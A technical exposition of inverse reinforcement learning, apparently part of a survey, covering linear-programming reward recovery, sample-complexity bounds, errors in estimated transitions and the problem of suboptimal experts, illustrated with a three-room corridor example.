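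But the program may also return a reward with a violation when a reward without one exists. Let the features be whether a room is at an end, (1, 0, 1), and how many windows it has, (0, 3, 1). Weights of 1 and 0.25 give the reward (1, 0.75, 1.25), under which "always go right" is the only optimal policy. The program returns weights of 1 and −1, which give (1, −3, 0). Its margins are −1.3, 1.7 and 3, for a score of 2.1, while no reward that makes the expert optimal scores above 1.67. An agent with the returned reward would never leave room 1. If violations counted triple instead of double, the program would return a reward that makes the expert optimal.

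Sampling can also produce a reward that doesn't make the expert optimal. In the earlier example, the expert goes left in room 1 and right in rooms 2 and 3, and there is one feature for each room. If the sample contains only rooms 2 and 3, the program returns (−1, −1, 1), and an agent with that reward would leave room 1, where the expert stays. The margin in room 1 is −18, but the program doesn't check it because room 1 isn't in the sample.

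Restricting the reward to features removes candidate rewards, possibly including the true one, while checking only some states lets in candidates under which the expert isn't optimal. Kamoutsi and colleagues call the first step tightening and the second relaxation.

### Learning from trajectories

When only trajectories are available, the observer can't compare actions state by state, because the expert's action is unknown in most states. Ng and Russell instead compare whole policies by the total reward each collects from the starting state $s_0$. Vaidyanath explains that if the starting state varies, one can add an artificial first state that leads to each real starting state with that state's probability of being the start.

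We can estimate the expert's total for feature $i$ by adding up the discounted feature values in each recording, $\phi_i(s_0) + \gamma\phi_i(s_1) + \gamma^2\phi_i(s_2) + \dots$, and averaging over the recordings. Each recording eventually stops, but discounting makes the missing part small. At a discount of 0.9, a recording of 50 steps omits at most about 0.05 from the total for a feature that lies between 0 and 1. If we write $\hat\mu_E$ for the list of estimated feature totals, the expert's estimated value for any weights $\alpha$ is $\alpha \cdot \hat\mu_E$.

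The algorithm then builds up a list of rival policies:

1. Start with one random policy $\pi_1$ and estimate its feature totals $\hat\mu_1$ by simulating it.
2. With $k$ rivals on the list, solve a linear program for the weights, each between −1 and 1, that maximise $\sum_{j=1}^{k} p\bigl(\alpha \cdot \hat\mu_E - \alpha \cdot \hat\mu_j\bigr)$.
3. Find the best policy for the reward with those weights, using any reinforcement learning method.
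4. Simulate that policy, add it to the list and return to step 2.

Vaidyanath says the user keeps going until "satisfied". The observer needs a simulator that can run any policy and a method for finding the best policy for any reward, but doesn't need the transition probabilities, which Adams and colleagues list as an input.

Suppose the corridor has one feature for each room, and the expert starts in room 1 and always goes right. Its feature totals are its discounted visits to each room, (1, 0.9, 8.1). Suppose also that the randomly chosen first policy walks to room 3, then alternates between rooms 2 and 3, with discounted visits of about (1, 4.74, 4.26). The expert does better if room 3 has a higher reward than room 2, so the program sets $R_2 = -1$ and $R_3 = 1$. Both policies have the same discounted visits to room 1, so $R_1$ doesn't affect the comparison and a solver may return any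 value for it, say 1.

Under the reward (1, −1, 1), the expert beats the only other policy on the list, but it isn't optimal. It collects 8.2, while an agent that stays in room 1 collects 10. Step 3 finds this policy and adds it to the list, with visits of (10, 0, 0). Because the new policy collects reward only in room 1, the program now lowers $R_1$ and returns (−1, −1, 1). The best policy for that reward is to go right everywhere, so this reward makes the expert optimal.

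Ng and Russell's theorem guarantees that no policy is better than the expert's, but the linear program here compares the expert only with the policies on its list. With 20 states and 4 actions, that list may hold a few dozen of a trillion possible policies. Step 3 can restore the guarantee because it searches for the best of all policies. If that policy collects no more reward than the expert, the expert is optimal from the starting state under the current reward. A user with accurate estimates and an exact planner could stop there with a proof.

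The loop is not guaranteed to reach that point. The program only penalises violations, so it may choose weights under which a rival already on the list beats the expert, and step 3 may then return that same rival. Parr calls this general technique constraint generation, which means adding constraints one at a time instead of listing them all, and says that in general it comes with no guarantees. He judges Ng and Russell's version "not very practical/efficient", though an important first step. Every round requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem, which Kamoutsi and colleagues call a significant computational burden when states and actions are continuous.

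Even a perfect run establishes only the weaker kind of optimality, from the starting state and not from every state.

### The mountain car and the continuous grid

Ng and Russell tried the feature-based approach on the mountain-car task, a standard test problem in which a car must reach the top of a hill. Shaz-5 restates the settings. The state is the car's position and velocity, both continuous, and the true reward is −1 per step, without discounting, until the car reaches the goal. The candidate rewards depended only on position and were weighted sums of 26 Gaussian-shaped features, each a smooth bump centred on one position. The recovered reward captured the structure of the true one.

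Twenty-six weights are far fewer than a table of positions and velocities would need, but leaving velocity out also made the algorithm's task much easier. Whether the car has reached the goal depends only on its position, so the true reward does too. An observer who didn't know this might have included velocity, and then a reward for going fast could also have explained the same driving.

The trajectory algorithm was tested on a continuous version of the 5×5 grid. The agent moves in a 1×1 square, and each action moves it 0.2 in one of the four compass directions, plus some noise. The true reward is 1 in the corner where both coordinates are between 0.8 and 1, and 0 elsewhere. The corner isn't absorbing, so the agent has to keep choosing to stay there. The features were two-dimensional Gaussian functions. Shaz-5 reports that the algorithm "produces reasonable solutions".

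This test is somewhat harder because the true reward is not among the candidates. It jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the corner square, which a finite sum of smooth bumps cannot do. At best, the algorithm can find a smooth hill near the corner. That is enough for an agent that only has to get there, and the experiment gives little reason to expect more, since the true reward again has a single good region.

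### Guarantees for continuous states

Checking a sample of states proves nothing about the states in between unless the margins change slowly from one state to the next. Dexter, Bello and Honorio made this precise in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees*. In their setting, the state is a number between −1 and 1, and there are finitely many actions. The observer knows the expert's policy exactly but not the transition probabilities, and can try any action in any state and see where it leads.

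They write everything in terms of an orthonormal basis, a sequence of functions $\phi_1, \phi_2, \dots$ such as suitably scaled sines and cosines, from which one can build up other functions. The density of the next state becomes

$$P_a(s' \mid s) = \sum_{i,j=1}^{\infty} \phi_i(s')\, Z^{(a)}_{ij}\, \phi_j(s)$$

so an infinite matrix $Z^{(a)}$ of coefficients describes each action. The reward is a weighted sum of the same functions. This loses nothing essential, because any part of the reward that the basis can't express averages out to zero after every transition and so can't affect which action is better. The expert's action is strictly better than $a$ in state $s$ if

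$$\alpha^\top F^{(a)} \phi(s) > 0, \qquad F^{(a)} = \sum_{r=0}^{\infty} \gamma^r \bigl(Z^{(a_1)}\bigr)^r \bigl(Z^{(a_1)} - Z^{(a)}\bigr)$$

where $\phi(s)$ is the column of all the basis functions' values at $s$.

The algorithm keeps only the first $k$ basis functions. For each action it draws $n$ states uniformly at random, observes one transition from each, and estimates $Z_{ij}$ as twice the average of $\phi_i(s')\phi_j(s)$. The factor of two offsets the uniform density, which is one half on an interval of length 2. To guarantee an estimate within 0.1 of the truncated matrix with 95 per cent probability, the bound requires about 138,000 transitions per action when $k = 5$ and about 5 million when $k = 25$.

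The algorithm then places check points along the interval so that every state is within a distance $c$ of one, and solves

$$\text{minimise } \sum_i |\alpha_i| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \alpha^\top \hat F^{(a)} \phi(\bar s) \ge 1 \text{ at every check point } \bar s \text{ and for every } a \ne a_1$$

where $\hat F^{(a)}$ is the estimate of $F^{(a)}$. With $c = 0.05$ and three actions, the algorithm uses 40 check points and 80 inequalities. If the weights' absolute values add up to 1 and the margin's slope is at most $\rho$, the margin can fall by no more than $c\rho$ between a state and the nearest check point.

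Whether that is small enough depends on how clearly some reward can separate the expert's action from the others. A problem is $\beta$-separable if some weights, with absolute values summing to 1, give the expert's action a margin of at least $\beta$ over every alternative in every state. The theorem requires $\beta$ to exceed $c\rho$ and the matrices to meet two further conditions. With enough samples, the algorithm then returns, with high probability, a reward that makes the expert's policy strictly optimal.

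In the corridor, the same program gives the rewards (−0.1, 0, 1) for the expert who always goes right. Their absolute values add up to 1.1, so the largest possible $\beta$ is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. For the expert who stays at whichever end it is in, the program gives (0, −1.9, 0.1), and $\beta$ is only 0.5. This expert is harder to explain because room 1 has to be good enough to stay in but not good enough to move to from room 2. The program gives a margin of at least 1 in every room, whereas Ng and Russell's program left a tie in room 1.

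For sines and cosines, Dexter and colleagues show that sufficiently smooth transition densities meet the conditions. The number of samples needed then grows roughly as $1/\beta^3$, so halving $\beta$ requires about eight times as many.

The theorem requires the absolute values of the entries in each row of $Z^{(a)}$ to add up to less than $1/(2\gamma)$. If an orthonormal basis contains a constant function, the entries in that function's row add up to exactly 1, because the probabilities of the next state do. The theorem then covers only discounts below one half. The constant part cancels when one compares two actions, so a sharper proof might avoid this restriction.

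The experiments fall outside the theorem for this reason. Dexter and colleagues generated random problems with three actions, a discount of 0.7 and polynomial transition densities. They report a bound of 1.45 on the row sums, where the theorem allows at most 0.71. The algorithm still behaved as predicted: as they varied $k$ and $n$, the logarithm of $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of failure, grew linearly with $n/k^2$, and problems with a smaller $\beta$ needed noticeably more samples. The appendix defines the correctness test using the estimated matrices, which is probably a slip, since a reward fitted to those matrices would nearly always pass. For several problems they also simulated the rewards from 100 starting states and found that the expert's action was best in all of them.

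The method is difficult to extend to states with many dimensions. Forty check points along a line become 2.56 million in four dimensions at the same spacing. When the state splits into parts that move independently, Dexter and colleagues avoid this by solving each part separately and adding up the rewards. This doesn't work for the mountain car, because its next position depends on its velocity.

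Kamoutsi and colleagues later allowed continuous actions as well, under smoothness assumptions that they describe as milder. They use features for both the cost (a reward with the sign reversed) and the value function, check a random sample of the constraints, and can work from recorded demonstrations and a simulator. Since the value function is one of the unknowns in their program, they don't have to solve a reinforcement learning problem in every round. They require the losses from all actions in all states to integrate to 1, which excludes constant costs.

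### Matching the expert without finding its reward

The trajectory algorithm compares policies only through their feature totals. If an apprentice's totals equal the expert's, both collect the same reward whatever the weights are, so the apprentice can match the expert's performance without knowing the true weights. Abbeel and Ng built their 2004 method on this observation. They state that their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward, but that the policy it finds still performs nearly as well as the expert under that reward. Syed, Bowling and Schapire also aimed to find a policy rather than the reward in 2008.

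Matching the expert's feature totals works only if the features include everything the expert cares about. In the corridor, suppose the only feature is being in an end room. An expert who starts in room 1 and always goes right has a feature total of 9.1. An apprentice can match this by choosing at random at the start either to stay in room 1 forever, with probability 0.81, or to go back and forth between rooms 1 and 2. This apprentice does as well as the expert if the expert values both end rooms equally, but not if the expert was going to room 3 for something found only there, because the apprentice never enters that room.

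## How much do errors in the estimated environment matter?

Ng and Russell's inequalities contain the true transition probabilities. An observer who has only estimated these probabilities solves the problem for a slightly different environment, and a reward that makes the expert optimal there may fail to do so in the real one. The risk is greatest when the reward makes another action exactly as good as the expert's in the estimated environment, because even a small estimation error can mean that the other action is better in the real one.

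The corridor expert that stays at either end and goes right from room 2 shows how an estimation error can produce a reward that makes the expert suboptimal. Suppose that "right" in room 2 fails one time in twenty, leaving the agent where it is, but the observer sees two failures in 20 tries. With this estimate and a small penalty, Ng and Russell's program returns the reward (0.78, −1, 1), which makes staying in room 1 and going right equally good in the estimated corridor. In the real corridor, an agent with that reward gets 7.80 by staying in room 1 and 7.90 by walking to room 3, so it leaves room 1, where the expert would stay.

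About a quarter of observers who try the action 20 times will see two or more failures. More trials make the error smaller, but even a slight overestimate of the failure rate gives a reward under which the expert should leave room 1. The chance of an overestimate rises towards one half as the number of trials grows.

### Demanding a margin in every state

Komanduru and Honorio proposed a program in 2019 that keeps the reward away from ties. Let $\hat m_{i,a}$ be the row for state $i$ and action $a$ of the theorem's matrix, calculated from the estimated transitions. The program is

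$$\text{minimise } \sum_i |R_i| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat m_{i,a} R \ge 1 \text{ for every state } i \text{ and every } a \ne a_1$$

This is a one-class support vector machine with hard margins and an L1 penalty. It has no $\lambda$ to tune and no bound $R_{\max}$, because minimising the sum already keeps the rewards small.

For the expert who always goes right in the original corridor, the constraints are $R_3 - R_2 \ge 1$ and $-R_1 + 0.1R_2 + 0.9R_3 \ge 1$. The reward (0, 0, 1) satisfies the first but reaches only 0.9 on the second. Lowering $R_1$ to −0.1 fixes this with a change of 0.1, whereas raising $R_3$ would require a change of 0.11, so the solution is (−0.1, 0, 1).

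The absolute values of this reward add up to 1.1, so the corridor's separability $\beta$ is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Separability is the largest margin that a reward can reach in every state when its absolute values add up to 1.

### Why an error of half the margin is harmless

If no entry of the estimated matrix is off by more than $\varepsilon$, the margin of any reward $R$ changes by at most $\varepsilon \sum_i |R_i|$. Komanduru and Honorio use this bound twice.

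1. Let $R^*$ be a reward whose absolute values add up to 1 and whose true margins are all at least $\beta$. Its margins in the estimated environment are at least $\beta - \varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is below $\beta$, the reward $R^*/(\beta - \varepsilon)$ therefore satisfies the program's constraints.
2. The program's solution $\hat R$ has the smallest sum of all rewards that satisfy them, so $\sum_i |\hat R_i| \le 1/(\beta - \varepsilon)$.
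3. The estimated margins of $\hat R$ are at least 1, so its true margins are at least $1 - \varepsilon/(\beta - \varepsilon)$. This is nonnegative whenever $\varepsilon \le \beta/2$.

An error below $\beta/3$ leaves a true margin of at least one half. For the expert who always goes right, $\beta/2$ is 0.45, so the estimate can be quite rough.

The expert who stays at the ends has a $\beta$ of about 0.5, and the matrix estimated from the two failures in 20 tries is off by at most 0.06. The program then returns the reward (0, −1.9, 0.12), whose true margins are 0.90, 1.12 and 2.12. The expert therefore remains strictly optimal, although the original program failed with the same bad estimate.

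An observer seldom knows $\beta$ in advance, because calculating it requires the true transitions. But the third step also works as a check afterwards. If $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute recovered rewards is below 1, the expert is strictly optimal in the true environment.

### How much data that takes

The proof concerns errors in the theorem's matrix, while data give estimates of transition probabilities. The matrix adds up visits over the whole future, so an error in the probabilities grows on the way. With $n$ states, Komanduru and Honorio show that it grows by a factor of at most

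$$G = 2\,\frac{(n-1)\gamma + 1}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Combining this with a standard bound on estimated probabilities, they find that, with $k$ actions, it is enough to have

$$\frac{16\,G^2}{\alpha\beta^2}\,\log\frac{4nk}{\delta}$$

samples, where $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. Every state must be reachable from the start in one step with probability at least $\alpha$. If one treats the discount and $\alpha$ as constants, the requirement is of order $n^2\log(nk)/\beta^2$. Problems in which the expert can at best tie, such as the boundary case in their geometric classification, have a $\beta$ of zero, and no finite amount of data is enough for them.

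With five states and the same $\beta$, the bound is about 70,000 times larger at a discount of 0.9 than at 0.1.

Komanduru and Honorio tested their program at a discount of 0.1 on 30 random problems with 5 states and 5 actions and 30 with 7 states and 7 actions, all with a $\beta$ of about 0.0032. They estimated the transitions from trajectories with randomly chosen actions, gave the same estimates to their program and to Ng and Russell's, and counted how often each recovered reward made the expert optimal under the true transitions. Their program succeeded in almost all trials once the number of samples reached the order given by the bound, while Ng and Russell's succeeded far less often.

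For 5 states and 5 actions, $n^2\log(nk)/\beta^2$ is about 8 million. The full bound, with a 5 per cent chance of failure and the most favourable $\alpha$, is about 700 million.

The comparison favours the new program in some respects. Komanduru and Honorio drew the problems themselves and kept only those that satisfied the separability condition in their theorem. They also don't report the $\lambda$ they gave the original program, which heavily affects its solution. With $\lambda$ above the threshold, the original would have returned a zero reward every time and passed every trial, because the test required only nonnegative margins. Still, the corridor shows that the original program has a real weakness, because it maximises a total that can be large even when two actions tie.

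### A lower bound with a wide gap

*A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2021) derives a minimum number of samples that any method needs, using a family of problems that are hard to tell apart. Each problem has two actions. The expert's action leads to every state with equal probability, while the other action's probabilities differ slightly from one problem to the next. Each problem comes with a reward that makes the expert optimal in that problem and in no other member of the family, so finding a correct reward also identifies the problem. Fano's inequality, which limits how reliably anyone can pick out one of many possibilities from limited data, then gives the minimum.

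For large $n$, this minimum number of samples is of order $n\log n$. A second version that keeps $\beta$ is of order $\log n/(n^2\beta^2)$. With fewer samples, any method picks the wrong problem at least half the time.

In both the second version and the 2019 bound, halving $\beta$ roughly quadruples the data needed, but their dependence on the number of states differs by a factor of about $n^4$. With 7 states, 7 actions and a $\beta$ of 0.0032, the lower bound is about 370 samples, while $n^2\log(nk)/\beta^2$ is about 19 million.

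Komanduru and Honorio repeated their experiment with five methods, adding multiplicative weights, Bayesian IRL and Gaussian process IRL to the earlier two. All five succeeded in fewer than half the trials when the number of samples was near or below the lower bound, and improved only well above it. These results are consistent with the theorem but do not show that the bound is close to the number of samples actually needed. The theorem also covers two actions and large $n$, while the experiment used seven states and seven actions.

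### Estimating the whole set

One good reward may be all that an apprentice needs. An observer who wants to choose among the candidates later needs the whole feasible set, and an estimated set can be wrong in two ways, by missing rewards that belong or by including rewards that don't. In 2023 Metelli and colleagues measured both with the Hausdorff distance. For the true set $\mathcal R$ and the estimated set $\hat{\mathcal R}$ it is

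$$\max\left\{\; \max_{r \in \mathcal R}\, \min_{\hat r \in \hat{\mathcal R}} \|r - \hat r\|_\infty,\;\; \max_{\hat r \in \hat{\mathcal R}}\, \min_{r \in \mathcal R} \|r - \hat r\|_\infty \right\}$$

where $\|r - \hat r\|_\infty$ is the largest difference between two rewards at any state, action and step. One takes the reward in either set that is worst served by the other set, and measures how far away its nearest counterpart is. Rewards in their setting lie between −1 and 1. Since zero belongs to both sets, no reward is ever more than 1 from the other set, so 1 is the worst possible score.

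The problems here last $H$ steps, and their rewards may depend on the state, the action and the step. If the observer knows the expert's policy, a small error in the estimated transitions changes the set of feasible rewards only a little. This follows from the explicit form. If we keep a feasible reward's values $V$ and losses $A$ but replace the true transitions with the estimated ones, we get a reward that is feasible in the estimated environment and differs from the original only by the effect of the error on the expected next value. If the new reward falls slightly outside the range from −1 to 1, scaling it down brings it back into range and keeps it feasible.

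Metelli and colleagues assume that the observer can try any action in any state at any step. For any algorithm that gets within $\varepsilon$ of the true set with probability $1-\delta$, they prove that some problem with $S$ states and $A$ actions requires a number of samples of order

$$\frac{H^3 S A}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\log\frac{1}{\delta} + S\right)$$

The logarithm in the bracket comes from a hard problem in which one action among many leads to a good state slightly more often than the rest, and the observer has to find it. The extra $S$ comes from another, in which each action can lead to many next states with slightly uneven probabilities, and the observer has to learn the whole pattern. To check one reward, it is enough to predict one value function accurately, and errors for different next states can cancel. The observer can't rely on this cancellation under the Hausdorff distance,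 because the set contains some reward for which the errors add up.

A simple algorithm matches this order, apart from logarithmic factors. It takes one sample of every action in every state at every step, updates its estimates, and repeats until all its confidence bounds are below $\varepsilon$. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, it can pool the samples, and $H^3$ becomes $H^2$ in both bounds.

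The lower and upper bounds on the number of samples have the same order, but the number actually needed remains uncertain. With 20 states, 4 actions, 12 steps, an accuracy of 0.1 and a 3 per cent chance of failure, the constants in the two theorems give about 78,000 samples as the minimum and 28 billion as sufficient.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) adapts the second hard problem to discounted MDPs and obtains a lower bound of order $S^2A/(\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2)$, where $1/(1-\gamma)$ replaces the number of steps.

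### A small error that reverses the answer

The continuity holds only if rewards can depend on the action. Metelli and colleagues give a two-step problem where it fails for state-only rewards, the kind used in Ng and Russell's original theorem.

The agent starts in a state with two actions. The first leads to state $s_+$ with probability $1/2 + \varepsilon/4$ and otherwise to $s_-$, where $\varepsilon$ now stands for the size of the error in the estimate. The second leads to each with probability one half. The expert takes the first action. Since the reward of the starting state is the same either way, the expert is optimal if and only if

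$$\frac{\varepsilon}{4}\bigl(R(s_+) - R(s_-)\bigr) \ge 0$$

So $s_+$ must be at least as good as $s_-$. Suppose the observer estimates the first probability as $1/2 - \varepsilon/4$. The requirement reverses, and $s_-$ must be at least as good as $s_+$. The reward that gives 1 to $s_+$ and −1 to $s_-$ is in the true set, but the closest reward in the estimated set gives 0 to both. The Hausdorff distance between the two sets is 1, the largest possible, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

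Such an error is easy to make. If the true probability of reaching $s_+$ is 0.5025, an observer who tries the action 1,000 times has a more than 40 per cent chance of seeing $s_+$ in fewer than half the tries.

With action-dependent rewards, the same mistake does little harm. Under the wrong estimate, the expert with the reward (1, −1) loses only $\varepsilon/2$ by taking the first action, and a bonus of $\varepsilon/2$ for that action offsets the loss, so the estimated set contains a reward very close to the true one. State-only rewards can't include this bonus because they don't depend on the action. The error would also have little effect on a rule that scored rewards by how much the expert loses, as in the reward compatibility of Lazzati and colleagues.

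Metelli and colleagues find similar jumps in two other restricted sets. If the reward must be the same at every step, a tiny error can move the set by at least 1/4. The set can also jump if rewards must meet a minimum margin, because a small error can push a reward below the threshold. Suppose the observer requires a margin of $\varepsilon/2$ at the start of the two-step problem. With rewards between −1 and 1, only (1, −1) reaches it. If the estimated probability is even slightly closer to one half, no reward does, and (1, −1) can't be scaled up because it is already at both bounds.

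This result is consistent with the guarantee for the hard-margin program because the error here is too large for the guarantee to apply. In the two-step problem, the separability at the start is only $\varepsilon/4$, while the mistaken estimate shifts the matrix by $\varepsilon/2$, four times what the guarantee allows. For any fixed problem with a positive $\beta$, a small enough error is harmless. In the counterexample, $\beta$ shrinks along with the error, so no single level of accuracy is good enough for every problem.

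### Learning from recordings and from interaction

Few observers can place the agent in any state they like. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2024) studies two more realistic settings. In the first, the observer has a fixed set of recordings from some data-collecting policy, labelled with what the expert would do in the states that occur. In the second, the observer can act in the environment and consult the expert while doing so, but must reach each state by acting from the start.

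Neither arrangement can guarantee accuracy in states that are hard to reach, so Zhao and colleagues weight errors by how often an evaluation policy visits each state. For each choice of $V$ and $A$ under consideration, they use the explicit form to compute two rewards, one with the true transitions and one with the estimated transitions. They then compare the policy's values under the two rewards, averaged over the states it visits. The score is the largest difference over all these choices of $V$ and $A$.

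With fixed recordings, the data must cover what the evaluation policy does. If $d_h(s,a)$ is the probability that a policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$, the condition is

$$\frac{1}{HS}\sum_{h,s,a} \frac{d_h^{\text{eval}}(s,a)}{d_h^{\text{data}}(s,a)} \le C^*$$

The coefficient $C^*$ is infinite if the evaluation policy ever does something the data-collecting policy never does. It is at most 1 if the two policies are the same and pick one action per state. The data don't need to cover anything the evaluation policy avoids.

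Their algorithm also subtracts a penalty from each estimated reward, with larger penalties where there are fewer data. With high probability, this keeps the estimate at or below the true reward for the same $V$ and $A$. Otherwise, a planner would favor state-action pairs whose rewards were overestimated. The penalty means that a policy that looks good under the estimate is good, provided that the estimate is accurate along at least one near-optimal policy.

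The table gives the orders for all the rewards in the explicit form, leaving out logarithmic factors and, in the first row, the dependence on $\delta$. Metelli and colleagues count single transitions, while Zhao and colleagues count episodes of $H$ steps and use a different measure of error. The rows therefore show how the amount of data needed grows, but they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Access to the environment | Sufficient | Necessary |
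|---|---|---|
| Any action in any state (Metelli and colleagues) | $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Fixed recordings (Zhao and colleagues) | $H^4S^2C^*/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^2SC^*\min\{S,A\}/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Interaction (Zhao and colleagues) | $H^4S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^3SA\min\{S,A\}/\varepsilon^2$ |

Ordinary reinforcement learning from fixed recordings needs a similar amount of data, with one factor of $S$ fewer. IRL needs the extra factor because its estimates must be accurate for every reward at once. If the observer considers only a shortlist of candidate rewards, the logarithm of the list's length replaces that factor, which is about 7 for a thousand candidates. Zhao and colleagues conclude that IRL is "not much harder than standard RL", which seems fair for fixed recordings. Their upper and lower bounds agree, apart from powers of $H$ and logarithms, only when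 there are at least as many actions as states, which is unusual.

The result for interaction needs more caution because its theorem requires $\varepsilon$ to be at most $H^{-9}(SA)^{-6}$. With 10 steps, 20 states and 4 actions, that is about $4 \times 10^{-21}$, far finer than anyone would want. The theorem therefore applies in the limit of small $\varepsilon$ and doesn't give a realistic estimate of how much data is needed.

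Learning from an expert that randomises also requires more data. An action the expert takes with probability $\Delta$ appears about once in $1/\Delta$ visits, and until it appears the observer may wrongly treat it as inferior. Zhao and colleagues therefore assume a minimum probability for every action the expert takes, and the amount of data required includes a term proportional to $1/\Delta$.

### When the recordings contain only the expert

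Recordings of an expert that picks one action per state contain no data on where the other actions lead. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, prove that when the data leave out some state-action pairs, even unlimited recordings don't determine the feasible set. The recordings do determine an inner set of rewards that are feasible whatever the missing transitions are, and an outer set of rewards that are feasible for at least one possible choice of those transitions. The true feasible set lies between the two.

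Suppose the observer has no map of the corridor and only watches the expert go right. As far as the observer can tell, "left" could be a shortcut from room 1 straight to room 3. If it were, an expert with the reward (0, 0, 1) would have taken it, so this reward is not in the inner set. It is still in the outer set, because it is feasible in the real corridor.

Lazzati and colleagues show that every reward in the inner set must give the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any other action in the same state. Such rewards can't describe an expert who gives up immediate reward for a later benefit, which makes the result similar to copying the policy. Data on where the other actions lead can remove this restriction. For intermediate cases, their algorithm sorts candidate rewards into those that are almost certainly feasible, those that almost certainly aren't, and those that can't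 be classified from the data.

Learning what the expert does takes less data than learning the environment if the expert picks one action per state, because one visit to a state reveals its choice there. Lazzati and Metelli bound the number of recordings needed to see every state the expert visits. If there are $S$ of these states and each appears in a recording with probability at least $p$, the chance of missing any of them in $N$ recordings is at most $S(1-p)^N$, so $\log(S/\delta)/p$ recordings are enough to keep that chance to at most $\delta$. With 20 states, the rarest of which appears in one recording in a hundred, about 600 recordings give 95 per cent confidence of seeing them all.

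*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how the error falls with the number of demonstrations when the learner has access to the environment. It considers rewards that are weighted sums of features and a method that chooses the reward and the policy with opposing objectives. With $n$ expert trajectories (whole recordings, not individual states), the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, apart from logarithmic factors. A matching lower bound shows that no method can improve on this rate in deterministic problems where the assumed form of the reward is correct. The paper measures the error in a norm that depends on the problem, so combinations of weights that barely affect behaviour need not become accurate at the same rate.

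## What happens when the expert is not optimal?

Suppose the corridor expert's true reward is (0, 0, 1), but in room 1 it mistakenly goes left and stays where it is, perhaps because it doesn't know that the corridor continues. In rooms 2 and 3 it correctly goes right. If it starts in room 1, it collects nothing, although it could have collected 8.1.

An observer who assumes optimality can't tell this expert from one who has good reason to stay at either end. For both, the inequalities reduce to

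$$R_3 \ge R_1 \ge 0.1R_2 + 0.9R_3$$

The true reward fails this test because 0 is less than 0.9. If $R_2 = 0$ and $R_3 = 1$, the reward in room 1 must lie between 0.9 and 1, so the observer infers from one mistake that the expert values room 1 nearly as much as room 3. An apprentice with the reward (0.95, 0, 1) repeats the mistake. If somebody locks room 3, the apprentice also makes a new mistake by walking from room 2 to room 1, which has no value to the expert.

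How a mistake distorts the inferred reward depends on where the expert makes it:

| The expert's one mistake | Conditions on the reward | What the observer concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in room 1 | $R_3 \ge R_1 \ge 0.1R_2 + 0.9R_3$ | Room 1 is nearly as good as room 3, or as good |
| Turns back in room 2 | $R_1 = R_2 = R_3$ | The expert is indifferent |
| Steps back from room 3 | $R_2 \ge R_3 \ge R_1$ | No room is better than room 2 |

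Turning back in room 2 removes all the information about the reward, but the result at least looks suspicious, whereas the other two mistakes lead to rewards that look ordinary.

### A wrong discount

Even when the expert makes no mistakes, the observer can cause similar harm by misjudging the expert's discount. Under the reward (0.5, 0, 1), always going right is optimal if the discount is 0.9 but not if it is 0.3. An observer who wrongly assumes 0.3 therefore rejects the true reward.

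The opposite error, assuming too high a discount factor, leads the observer to mistake impatience for a preference. An expert with the reward (0.5, 0, 1) and a discount factor of 0.3 stays in room 1, because staying is worth 0.71 and crossing only 0.63. If the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.9, then with the other rewards fixed, the inequalities require a reward of at least 0.9 for room 1, almost twice the true one.

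*On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proposes learning the discount together with the reward. The method samples 20 discounts and, for each one, fits a reward to 80 per cent of the recorded state-action pairs. It then keeps the discount whose policy best predicts the remaining 20 per cent. The experiments applied this to Ng and Russell's linear program, among other methods, in four kinds of grid world where the expert's discount was 0.99. The best discount was below 0.99 in all four, however much data the learner had.

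The paper explains this with a bound on how much worse than the expert the apprentice can be. One part of the bound comes from limited data and grows with the assumed discount $\hat\gamma$. The other comes from planning with a discount below the true $\gamma_0$:

$$\frac{\gamma_0 - \hat\gamma}{(1-\gamma_0)(1-\hat\gamma)}\,R_{\max}$$

With $\gamma_0 = 0.99$ and $\hat\gamma = 0.9$, this part alone is $90R_{\max}$, while no policy can collect more than $100R_{\max}$. The bound may explain the direction of the effect but not its size.

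Part of the argument is also doubtful. The paper claims that a higher discount makes more policies optimal for some reward, which makes overfitting easier, and that only one policy is optimal at a discount of zero. But the paper allows any reward with a single best immediate action in each state, including the reward for imitation, so even at a discount of zero, every policy that picks one action per state is optimal for some allowed reward. This doesn't affect the experimental results, which are scored by the number of states where the apprentice's action differs from the expert's. However, a discount that predicts the expert well may not be the expert's own, and the reward fitted with it may not be close to the true one.

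### Why the inequalities cannot expose a mistake

If rewards can depend on the action, an observer can't detect a mistake from any policy that picks one action per state, because the reward for imitation makes every such policy optimal. If rewards depend only on the state, two of the corridor's eight policies might make an observer suspicious, because they are optimal only under constant rewards. But the expert that mistakenly stays in room 1 follows one of the other six, and the reward (0.95, 0, 1) makes that policy the only optimal one.

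Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe the problem in terms of planners. A planner is any function that takes a reward and returns a policy, so it includes all of the agent's biases and blind spots. The observer sees the policy and wants to split it into a planner and a reward. The mistaken corridor expert allows at least these splits:

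| Planner | Reward | Why the expert stays in room 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, except that it always stays in room 1 | (0, 0, 1) | By mistake |
| Optimal | (0.95, 0, 1) | It likes room 1 |
| Always chooses the worst policy | (−0.95, 0, −1) | It dislikes room 1 and defeats its own aims |
| Ignores the reward | Zero everywhere | It has no aim |
| Takes the largest immediate reward | 1 for the expert's action in each room, 0 for other actions | It wants to do what it does |

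Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward fits any policy, because a planner could return that policy whatever the reward is. Watching an optimal expert in many environments can narrow down its reward, but this doesn't necessarily help if the expert is not optimal, because its planner can be wrong in every environment.

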